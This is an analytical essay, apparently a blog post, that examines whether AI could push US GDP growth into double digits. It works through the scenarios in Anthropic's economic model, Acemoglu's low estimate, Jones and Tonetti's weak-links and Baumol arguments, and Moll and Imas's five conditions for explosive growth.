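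| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because the economy is 32 percent larger but their share of it is about 45 percent instead of about 60 percent. Compared with the same economy without AI, capital income is 81 percent higher and wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower. Wages in other jobs are about a third higher because those workers are relatively scarce. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up what cognitive workers lose.

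High growth and high unemployment therefore appear together, a combination Amodei had called possible in Davos. The level of unemployment depends on how fast cognitive wages fall. If these wages adjust at once, they end up 42 percent lower and unemployment stays near 3 percent. If they adjust very slowly, unemployment reaches 15 percent. GDP varies much less, from 37 percent above the no-AI path in the first case to 29 percent above it in the second.

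### From cheaper tasks to GDP

Anyone can check the first step of the calculation. AI's contribution to TFP is approximately

TFP gain = 0.6 × m × d × a

The 0.6 is labor's share of costs, and it is in the formula because AI makes human work cheaper. The formula gives gains of 0.7 percent for the modest scenario, 3.2 percent for the substantial one and 14.4 percent for the extreme one. The reported gains are 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent.

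The approximation is too high in the extreme scenario because tasks in the model are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5. When AI makes some tasks much cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on them, so further savings on those tasks matter less. A more exact version takes this into account:

TFP multiple = 1 ÷ [1 − 0.6 × m × d × (1 − e^(−a/2))]²

With the extreme inputs this is 1.130, a gain of 13.0 percent. Faster discovery of new ideas adds the remaining 0.4.

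Most of the difference between the 13 percent TFP gain and the 32 percent GDP gain comes from added capital. When AI takes over a task, the money that used to go to wages goes to computers and other equipment. Demand for capital rises, so its owners earn more and build more of it. The table splits each GDP gain into its parts using standard growth accounting, in log points, with the average of the income shares with and without AI.

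| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher TFP | 0.7 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| Added capital | 0.9 | 5.4 | 21.2 |
| Fewer people working | −0.1 | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| GDP gain these imply | 1.6% | 8.3% | 34% |
| GDP gain in the paper | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

Added capital contributes more to GDP growth than higher TFP does in every scenario. In the extreme scenario, the same TFP gain and job losses would raise GDP by only about 8 percent without the added capital.

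### Where the capital comes from

The extreme scenario requires an investment boom with no American precedent. Capital in the model starts out worth 3.5 times annual output, so a stock 56 percent larger than it would otherwise have been in 2030 means extra capital worth about two years of output, or more than $60 trillion. The country would have to add nearly all of it in the three and a half years after mid-2026, at an average of about $18 trillion a year. That is around half of the country's output in those years, on top of ordinary investment, which takes up about another quarter. For comparison, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together plan to spend up to $520 billion in 2026.

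Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rent. They don't model people's decisions to save, and they allow for some of the money to come from abroad. In the extreme scenario, the return on capital after depreciation rises from 6.5 percent to 8.3 percent, which is enough to attract all the extra capital. They acknowledge that this elasticity of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would suggest. They chose it because the capital that does cognitive work is mostly computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two.

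That is a fair reason to expect data centers to go up quickly, but $60 trillion worth is a lot to build. Cheaper chips could reduce the cost, but the model has only one kind of capital, so it can't be used to estimate by how much.

If the elasticity is 1 instead of 3, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent. Average growth from mid-2026 to 2030 falls from just over 10 percent a year to about 7.5 percent, and the average wage ends up 9 percent lower than without AI. With an elasticity of 6, the GDP gain is 37 percent, and if any amount of capital is available at an unchanged return, it is 43 percent. In the substantial scenario, the gain varies much less, between 6 and 10 percent.

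Scarce capital can also make moderate AI progress bad for workers. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's m, d and a with the extreme scenario's job disruption and a capital elasticity of 1. In this combination, GDP rises by 7 percent, but total labor income falls by an amount equal to 4 percent of GDP.

### How long could it last?

The 15.4 percent growth rate covers only the twelve months before the start of 2030. It is a change in logarithms, equivalent to ordinary growth of about 16.6 percent. GDP at the start of 2030 is 40 percent higher than in mid-2026, so growth averages about 10 percent a year over the three and a half years, and roughly 7.5 percent a year before the final year.

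The final year is also when AI takes over work fastest. In the model, m and d follow S-shaped curves, which start slowly, steepen and level off at a ceiling. AI can affect at most the 62 percent of work that is cognitive, and can do at most all of that work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because the model leaves out robots. The table extends their extreme curves by a few years, with the gain per task still rising at the same pace.

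| Start of year | Share of all work done with AI | AI's addition to TFP growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 7% | 1.7 points |
| 2029 | 17% | 3.8 points |
| 2030 | 30% | 6.1 points |
| 2031 | 42% | 7.1 points |
| 2032 | 51% | 6.5 points |
| 2033 | 57% | 5.2 points |
| 2034 | 60% | 4.1 points |
| 2035 | 61% | 3.3 points |

On these assumptions, growth would stay very fast for a few years after 2030, if enough capital kept arriving, and then slow down. Even if AI did all cognitive work at no cost, the exact formula gives a one-time rise in TFP of about 2.6 times. This is a very large level effect, which raises growth only temporarily. The paper is evidence that a few years of double-digit growth in the United States are consistent with standard economics under these inputs, but it doesn't support the "sustained" growth in Amodei's January essay.

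### From 1.4 percent of work to 30 percent

All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 estimates of 0.14 for m and 0.10 for d, which mean that AI is involved in about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. To reach the extreme scenario's 30 percent by 2030, that share has to grow 21-fold, or by about 140 percent a year. The substantial scenario needs it to grow by about 85 percent a year and the modest one by about 35 percent.

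Both starting values are rough. The 0.14 comes from late-2025 data on how much of each occupation's time goes to tasks for which people already use Claude significantly at work. Tasks where Claude only assists count half. For diffusion, Korinek and colleagues started from a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI in late 2025. They settled on 10 percent because firms that use AI do so for only some of their work.

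The 2030 values of m instead span published ratings of which tasks language models could feasibly help with, and the extreme scenario's 0.5 is near the high end. Part of the rise from 0.14 to 0.5 may therefore come from measuring what people could do with AI rather than what they do with it. This would make the rise easier to achieve than it looks, but it doesn't show how quickly people will adopt AI.

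The scenarios also differ in their starting points. The gain per task in mid-2026 is 0.30 in the modest scenario and 0.45 in the extreme one. Both values are in line with field trials and with results at firms that use AI heavily, but they are well below the 1.6, or a fivefold gain in productivity, that Anthropic researchers estimated from conversations with Claude. In the extreme scenario, the gain rises a third of the way from 0.45 to 1.6 by 2030.

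Diffusion matters as much as ability, because the formula multiplies them. Jack Clark quoted the $44 trillion in Bangkok, but in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), he said the technology would "make its way into the economy more slowly" than people think, even as it kept improving very fast. In the model, this means combining the extreme values of m and a with a lower d. If d is 0.2, as in the modest scenario, the approximate TFP gain falls from 14.4 percent to 4.8 percent.

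In Potlogea and Ho's simulations with GATE, world growth exceeds 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth is slower in Anthropic's model when AI actually does 30 percent of the work.

### What the model leaves out

Some of the omissions make the growth figures too low. The most important is probably robotics. If machines could also do physical work, the 62 percent ceiling would disappear, and fewer human tasks would remain to hold back the rest. The model also ignores improvements in work that machines already did before 2024.

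Faster research adds surprisingly little to growth in the model, given how much AI companies expect from it. Research spending rises slowly as a share of GDP, and AI doesn't change that trend, so if AI makes GDP 32 percent higher, research spending is also 32 percent higher. Ideas accumulate slowly, so even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. Any growth from Amodei's scenario of a century of progress in biology within a decade would be additional. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect "likely a lower bound", because better ideas in the model do not lead to more automation or better AI.

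Yet Anthropic says in *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, that the extreme scenario would probably require such feedback, with AI improving itself. The paper doesn't model that process. Instead, it assumes the result, a rapid rise in what AI can do and how well it does it. Adding research feedback to the model would therefore raise growth only to the extent that these assumptions don't already include it.

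Weak demand would reduce growth. The model calculates how much the economy can produce and assumes that all of it is bought. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that mass layoffs would normally cut consumer spending and cause further damage. This matters most in the extreme scenario, where unemployment exceeds the annual peak of just under 10 percent reached after the 2008 financial crisis. In the short run, though, building data centers adds to demand, and the model leaves that out too.

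The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and catastrophes caused by AI, all of which would lower output. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) adds political obstacles to the list, such as opposition to data centers or demands to pause AI development. Displaced workers in the model earn the full wage of their new occupation from the first day, although real workers would need time to learn the job.

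Lower saving could also slow growth, because people who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now. They might demand a higher return before lending money for this investment. Korinek and colleagues plan to include this effect in a later version and say it could raise the return on capital substantially. Less capital would then be available at any given return, and GDP would rise by less.

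The starting labor share is also uncertain. The model uses 60 percent, while Axios reports a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because official measures of the labor share differ in what they cover. Using 53 percent would lower the approximate TFP gain in the extreme scenario from 14.4 percent to 12.7 percent, though the larger capital share would mean that added capital contributes more to output.

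The omissions don't all bias the model's growth estimates in the same direction. For growth before 2030, I worry more about capital and demand than about robots, since robots would also have to be built and put to work in large numbers within three years. According to Anthropic, some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

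### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI in August 2026, through the polling company Morning Consult. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also estimated how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long someone who lost a job to it would need to find work in a new occupation. The model then projected the economy from each person's answers, so respondents didn't have to forecast GDP themselves.

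The median result is 5.3 percent growth in 2030, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. The median respondent expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030 but thinks people will use it for only 40 percent of what it can do.

Opinions vary widely. The middle half of the answers imply growth of 3 to 10 percent in 2030, so about a quarter imply double-digit growth, though those respondents might not have predicted it themselves. About 30 percent of adults expect AI to save no time on a task that suits it, while 49 percent expect it to at least halve the time.

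These growth figures are based on answers from only 3,259 of the people surveyed. Some of the others answered questions about 2027 instead of 2030. The model also could not use answers from anyone who replied "not sure" to a whole question, so people with firm opinions about AI may be overrepresented.

The results also depend heavily on how the survey measures AI's expected abilities. Based on answers about the eight tasks, the median worker in a cognitive occupation expects AI to be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When the same workers were asked about their own working hours, the median answer was 27 percent. Using that lower figure in the model would put m at about 0.17, below even the modest scenario.

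## Can a few slow tasks hold back the whole economy?

Many economists accept that AI will make some tasks extremely cheap but still expect growth to rise only modestly. Most products require many different tasks, and AI may leave some of them as slow and costly as before. Economists call those tasks weak links. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle. According to Conversable Economist, the accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of economic development, in which the weakest part of a complicated process limits the whole.

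### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, who first circulated it in 2024. He multiplied two numbers:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Under a version of Hulten's theorem, a small saving on a task lowers total costs in proportion to the task's share of those costs. If a task makes up 5 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, total costs fall by 0.5 percent.

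Acemoglu assumed that about 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He expected AI to save 27 percent of labor costs on these tasks. Since labor makes up about 57 percent of total costs, that is a 15.4 percent saving on the automated tasks, or 0.71 percent across all tasks. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stresses that this is the total for ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year figure to less than 0.55 percent after allowing for "hard" tasks, such as diagnosing a cough, where success depends on context and is difficult to measure.

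The 23 percent figure is out of date because AI has become cheaper. It comes from research on image-recognition systems, which companies had to adapt separately to each use. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis find that the price of AI has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to the abstract of their article reprinted in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. If firms used AI for every exposed task, Acemoglu's formula would give 3.1 percent over ten years. The right figure is probably lower, because firms still have to pay to install the systems and check their work.

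The 20 percent also looks too low for a ten-year estimate, since Anthropic's model starts from 14 percent in mid-2026 and reaches 20 to 50 percent by 2030. The 27 percent looks more accurate, because the model's mid-2026 productivity gains correspond to savings of 26 to 36 percent.

It is less clear whether AI has made the distinction between easy and hard tasks obsolete. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that models pass medical licensing and bar exams. But exams have marking schemes, which makes them easy in Acemoglu's sense. METR, an organization that tests AI models, has better evidence. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. METR's tests mostly involve software, though, so they are weak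 evidence about nursing or teaching.

Even with generous inputs, the formula doesn't produce anything near double-digit growth. If AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it for all of them, and it cuts labor costs on them by 36 percent, TFP rises by about 10 percent over ten years, or one percentage point a year. Anthropic's extreme scenario uses nearly the same multiplication but has a larger TFP gain by 2030, because AI does 30 percent of all work instead of 4.6 percent and the gain on each piece of work is about three times as large.

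Acemoglu's critics have changed his inputs and questioned what he left out. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure, according to the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he set aside AI's effect on research, where even mild changes could double productivity growth. That is a fair complaint about an estimate of AI's whole effect, but it matters less for whether cheaper tasks alone can produce fast growth.

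### When tasks become free

Hulten's theorem works only for small savings, so tasks that become free need a more general formula.

Let s be the share of spending that goes to those tasks and σ (sigma) the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which is below one when tasks are weak links. If P is the cost of a unit of output, and its value today is 1, then:

P^(1−σ) = (1 − s) + s × (new price of the cheaper tasks ÷ old price)^(1−σ)

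When the new price is zero, the last term disappears and P equals (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ)). With the same workers and machines all still in use, output rises as much as its unit cost falls:

output multiple = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the economy. If it became free, the one-time gain in output would be 2 percent if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is near zero, and 4 percent if σ is 0.5. Spread over five years, either gain would add less than one percentage point to annual growth.

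The gain comes from moving workers to the tasks that haven't been automated. In a restaurant with five cooks and five waiters on equal pay, σ is zero if every meal needs fixed amounts of cooking and service. If a machine does all the cooking at no cost, the cooks can become waiters and the restaurant can serve twice as many meals, as the formula predicts when s is one half. If the cooks go home instead, the restaurant serves no more meals than before, because the five waiters are already busy.

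Jones and Tonetti use a version of the formula in which displaced workers and machines stay idle. Its exponent is −σ/(1−σ), which gives much smaller gains. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP and calculate that making it free would raise output by a little less than a fifth when σ is 0.3. If all the displaced workers and machines found other uses, the gain would be 78 percent.

The same assumption seems to explain a result in Charles Jones's 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. According to Conversable Economist, the article finds that GDP would rise by only 19 percent if AI replaced half of all economic inputs. The version with idle workers gives exactly this result at σ of 0.2. If everyone were back at work, the gain would be 138 percent.

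For many years, the outcome will probably fall between these cases. Accountants can't become electricians in a week, but few would stay idle for the rest of their lives. The table shows how much growth depends on whether they find other work. Its last two columns give the share of today's spending that would have to become free for output to grow by 10 percent a year for ten years from this source alone.

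| σ | Gain if a third becomes free, inputs move | Gain, inputs idle | Share needed, inputs move | Share needed, inputs idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | 0% | 61% | Impossible |
| 0.2 | 66% | 11% | 53% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 19% | 49% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 125% | 50% | 38% | 61% |

If the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year anyway, AI has less to add. When inputs move, this lowers the share needed from 38 to 31 percent at a σ of 0.5, and from 61 to 53 percent when σ is near zero.

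Including new capital, which the formula leaves out, would lower these shares further. If capital earns 40 percent of income and grows as fast as output, the shares needed from AI alone are about 25 and 44 percent. New goods could also raise output, although Jones and Tonetti doubt that adding tasks helps when every task is essential. They treat inventions mainly as better ways to do old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

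Output rises less when tasks become cheaper than when they become free. If half of spending goes to tasks that become 90 percent cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, output rises by 131 percent. Making those tasks free would raise it by 300 percent.

### What people buy when some things become cheap

Consumers, like firms, create weak links, because they can't easily replace health care with films and software. Someone with a broken leg still needs a nurse, and people who can already watch any film they like spend their extra money on something else. This limits how much richer cheap films and software can make them.

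Suppose half of spending goes to goods and services that AI can make and half to those it can't, with σ at 0.5. Suppose also that the price of everything AI makes falls tenfold three times in a row.

| Price of AI-made goods | Share of spending on them | Output gain from the latest price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 50% | – |
| 10% of today's | 24% | 131% |
| 1% | 9% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 14% |

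The third price cut is as impressive an engineering achievement as the first, but it adds only about a ninth as much to output, because by then people spend 97 percent of their money on things AI can't make.

Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) summarized it as growth being limited by "what's essential and yet hard to improve". AI Frontiers reports that health care already accounts for about 18 percent of American GDP and 13 percent of employment. If AI makes other sectors more productive but barely changes hospitals, spending and workers will move toward hospitals, and the whole economy's growth will increasingly depend on how fast hospitals improve.

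Computers are the best test so far of whether slow tasks can hold back the economy. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income going to information technology has fallen since the dot-com boom, from 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent. Computer prices dropped so much that the share fell even though computer use grew enormously.

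People may also keep some weak links by choice. Jones notes that a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, at chess, but chess is more popular than ever and people still prefer to watch human players. If a growing share of income goes to live music, sport and personal attention, that part of the economy can expand only as fast as the number of people providing it, or the price others will pay, however good robots become, because customers are paying for a human.

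Understanding AI's *How consumer demand could limit AI-driven growth* uses a similar point to question forecasts of 30 percent growth, arguing that automating some jobs is very different from automating all of them. The demand argument is weaker against 10 percent growth. In the example above, the first price cut alone would produce almost 9 percent growth a year if it were spread over ten years. Demand limits growth later, once the cheap goods are a small part of what people buy.

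### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones combined automation and Baumol's disease in a 2019 model of AI. In their model, weak links can hold growth down as long as people must do some of the work, but growth can become explosive if AI takes over all production and research. They assumed a path for automation, whereas Charles Jones and Tonetti measured how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past and let new ideas determine the future pace.

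They estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They got these figures by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarizes published material, and they call the measurement "heroic". Machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had kept doing only the tasks they did in 1950, TFP growth since then would have been 87 percent lower. On this account, most of the benefit from automation comes from moving tasks to machines that keep improving.

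The model then simulates a loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and tried two rates of machine improvement.

In Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business. Incomes in 2060 are then 13 percent higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. The abstract of an earlier version gave gains of 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060.

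The slow path has a surprising destination. In the model's middle case, where the share of tasks people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, long-run growth depends on a number called Φ (phi), which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

With population growing by 1 percent a year and Φ at 0.95, long-run growth in the model is 19 percent, but the economy takes far longer than a century to reach that rate. If Φ were 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9 percent, and if it were above 1, growth would become explosive. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to tell which of these outcomes to expect, so the model is more useful for the next few decades than for the distant future.

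In the fast calibration, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones's slides from May 2026 show a newer version, with growth of 7.3 percent by about 2030 and 13 percent by 2040. On that path, double-digit growth would begin in the mid-2030s.

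The American economy isn't on the fast path yet. Growth in the March version starts at 4.2 percent, twice the actual rate in 2025. But the result shows that weak links delay Amodei's figures by about a decade without ruling them out, even in a model built partly to explain why growth would accelerate slowly.

If people had to keep doing 5 percent of tasks forever, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. Their examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Making the other 95 percent free would still multiply output about 3.6 times if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.3, even if the labor and capital no longer needed for those tasks sat idle. That increase would mean growth of almost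 14 percent a year if spread over ten years, or 4.4 percent a year over thirty.

Charles Jones draws a similar conclusion in his journal article. He thinks growth will accelerate only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, and he expects this to take decades. As an example of delay, he cites self-driving cars, which still aren't everywhere more than 20 years after a famous race for such vehicles in 2005. But in his slides, he predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

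### Is the model out of date?

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago. Coey accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect rapid growth.

He first suggests letting companies aim their research at bottlenecks. In the model, every new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, so the hardest tasks are automated last. In a real economy, the scarcest tasks pay best, and a company that automated one could make a lot of money. The objection is sensible, but companies have always had that incentive, and the historical rate of automation already includes its effect. Growth would speed up only if AI made such research more successful than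 it used to be.

Coey thinks AI could change the equation for producing ideas by helping scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. AI may also improve itself faster than it improves anything else. Jones and Tonetti's model can't represent a burst of progress in AI alone because it has only one stock of ideas. Both points are reasons to expect faster growth than the model predicts, unless research bottlenecks absorb the gains.

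He also proposes adding digital workers, AI systems whose number can grow with investment. They would relieve the model's main constraint, the slow growth of the human workforce. But Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely in any task where machines are cheaper, and a digital worker is a machine that is good at many tasks. Adding digital workers therefore changes the result only if one assumes that they can do more tasks than the machines already in the model, or do them sooner.

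Coey's last point is that the model leaves out tasks that people and machines do together. It assigns each task to one or the other, so in the model better software doesn't help a nurse with the tasks she still does. If AI also made people faster at the slow tasks, those tasks would hold back output less. Coey admits that suggesting changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

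A more direct reply is that robots will remove the weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labor around the end of this decade, and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040 as a result. Once people are no longer the bottleneck, how well one task substitutes for another would hardly matter, and something else, such as energy, would limit growth.

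The logic is right, and Jones himself describes a path from cognitive AI to better robots that can do physical work. The date is much harder to defend. Bayesian Investor relies on METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and argues that this progress will carry over to physical work, but AI Frontiers reported in May 2026 that robots still struggled to fold laundry and wash dishes. Bayesian Investor also rightly points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, and so contain almost none of the recent progress. The historical rate may therefore be a poor guide to the next ten years, though the gap in the data doesn't prove that the rate has changed.

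### How uncertain is sigma?

Jones and Tonetti infer σ from studies of how easily capital replaces labor. One review of those studies finds an average of 0.3, while two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits, because firms can replace workers by automating new tasks as well as by using more of one task and less of another. According to Bayesian Investor, σ is 0.2 in a newer version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. Anthropic's model uses 0.5.

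These studies mostly measure responses to moderate changes in prices and wages. None covers a case where a large part of the economy's work became free. In that case, firms might replace scarce tasks more easily if they had years to redesign their products, or less easily once they had used up the obvious ways to do it.

The falling income share of computers also doesn't settle whether a few slow tasks can hold back the economy. If computers had kept doing the same tasks, even a tenfold fall in their price since the dot-com boom would have cut their share of income from 4.3 percent to about 0.9 percent, with σ at 0.3. Their share fell only to 3.0 percent, presumably because firms kept finding new tasks for them. The decline therefore supports the weak-links argument, but it also shows how far new uses can offset weak links.

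### How many tasks, and how soon?

Jones and Tonetti's equations can also show how fast machines would have to take over work for GDP to grow by 10 percent a year. If capital's share of income is steady, then:

growth per person = rate at which people improve + (share of remaining human tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − σ))

If population grows by 1 percent a year and people get 0.5 percent better at their work each year, then with σ at 0.3, machines would have to take over about 5.6 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. At that rate, the remaining tasks would halve in 12 years. The rate starts at 1.7 percent in the private business calibration, which would halve them in 41 years, and at 4 percent in the computer calibration.

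Changing σ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the required rate from 6.4 percent to 4 percent. The two camps differ by much more than this on how fast automation will go. Bayesian Investor even expects that, with his own assumptions about robots, Jones's model would produce the growth he predicts. AI Frontiers traces the dispute between Acemoglu and Korinek to the same question. Acemoglu thinks AI will be unable to do the hard tasks for the foreseeable future, while in Korinek's scenarios AI gradually becomes able to do them.

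People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about how much work it will take over. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI would improve. Some of that disagreement may be about σ, but regulation, the cost of installing AI and customers' preference for human service would also affect how many tasks people hand over to AI.

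Suppose all cognitive work, the main kind that Amodei's powerful AI would do, became free over ten years, with σ at 0.3 and ordinary growth of 2 percent a year continuing. If cognitive work is a third of the economy and everyone it employed moves to other work, GDP grows by about 8 percent a year. If it is half of the economy, GDP grows by about 13 percent a year. If the displaced workers and their equipment stay idle, growth is only about 4 percent in the first case and about 5 percent in the second.

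## How have economists answered, and what odds do they give?

Most economists who have answered the AI leaders think that growth of 10 percent a year is possible in theory but unlikely soon. Moll and Imas make this case most directly. They call themselves "extremely bullish on AI", think the explosion in its abilities has already begun, and accept that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth with reasonable-looking numbers. But they consider rates above 10 percent in advanced economies "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years.

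They suggest annual growth of 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast. Even this baseline would be a big change, because an economy growing 4.5 percent a year for 15 years ends up about 44 percent larger than one growing 2 percent a year.

### Five conditions

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth would require all of the following:

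- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. If they shift their spending to personal services, messy jobs or scarce materials, cheap AI output counts for less and less.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

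Several of the five conditions have a common cause, so multiplying their probabilities would probably understate the chance that all five hold. An AI that could do most jobs could presumably also do research, and it would leave fewer human services for people to spend their money on. Moll and Imas don't multiply the probabilities, but if the conditions were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, all five would hold only about 3 percent of the time.

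Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI soon learns to do nearly all work. Suppose also that each condition has a 90 percent chance of holding if it does, and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now about 13 percent, four times the earlier figure.

Some of the links work in the other direction. Fast automation could put so many people out of work that firms struggle to find customers, and more capable AI is also more useful to hackers. The true chance of all five holding could therefore be lower than in this example.

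### Are all five necessary?

Of the conditions for double-digit growth, explosive progress in research is probably the least necessary. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* assumes no additional technologies and no self-improving AI. Using the US government's tables of what each industry buys from the others, it estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year. The estimate covers only physical output, which is just part of GDP, and it relies on the claim that an AI capable of cognitive work could also do physical work because the necessary machines would be fairly easy to build.

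In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent with almost no contribution from faster research, though AI might need to speed up its own development to reach the level of capability the scenario assumes by 2030.

Automation doesn't have to reach every part of the economy either, at least for a short boom. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* modifies a growth model of Davidson's by capping the share of tasks that AI could ever do. The table shows some of the results for the world economy.

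| Most tasks AI can ever do | Peak growth per year | How long double-digit growth lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | Never starts |
| 40% | 12% | 6 years |
| 60% | 23% | 11 years |
| 80% | 44% | 15 years |
| 100% | 85% | Without end |

The figures come from an older model and aren't much use as forecasts, but the pattern is informative. If at most 40 percent of tasks can be automated, the world gets six years of double-digit growth, which at most roughly doubles its output. Growth then slows because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Potlogea and Ho's simulations, with enormous investment, also produced a boom without full automation.

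Cyber incidents would have to keep getting worse to hold growth down. If they destroyed 3 percent of output every year, the economy would be 3 percent smaller than otherwise, but after the first year it would grow just as fast. Incidents could do more lasting damage by destroying data centers and factories, or by making firms afraid to use AI.

Customers and investment are much harder to do without. Firms won't keep making things that nobody buys. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by 32 percent, but it would raise it by only about 8 percent without the added capital. Customers don't all have to be workers, though, because firms that build data centers also buy things, and governments can spend money or give it to people who have lost their jobs.

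So Moll and Imas overstate their case when they say that all five conditions must hold. A few years of double-digit growth would require fast but incomplete automation, heavy investment, and enough demand. Sustaining that rate for 15 years would probably also require people to keep spending on what AI makes, and either near-complete automation or explosive technical progress.

### Do insiders extrapolate from their own industry?

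Moll and Imas think insiders expect so much growth mainly because they extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. Amodei's revenue argument fits this description, since he started from the growth of AI companies' sales. Moll and Imas add that wishful or self-interested thinking and the elegant mathematics of growth theory may also contribute. But a forecast reached by bad reasoning can still be right. People at AI companies know more than most economists about what AI will soon be able to do, but they have no similar advantage in predicting how quickly hospitals or builders will use it.

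Moll has disagreed with industry leaders before. *The Power of Substitution*, by Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, reviews the 2022 argument over whether Germany could cope without Russian gas. One side predicted economic collapse. Moll's side predicted "substantial but manageable" costs, a forecast rejected by the head of the chemical company BASF, among others. Russia cut off the gas that summer, but households and firms adapted, so the economy did not collapse. Even so, German workers in 2022 suffered their largest real wage losses since the Second World War.

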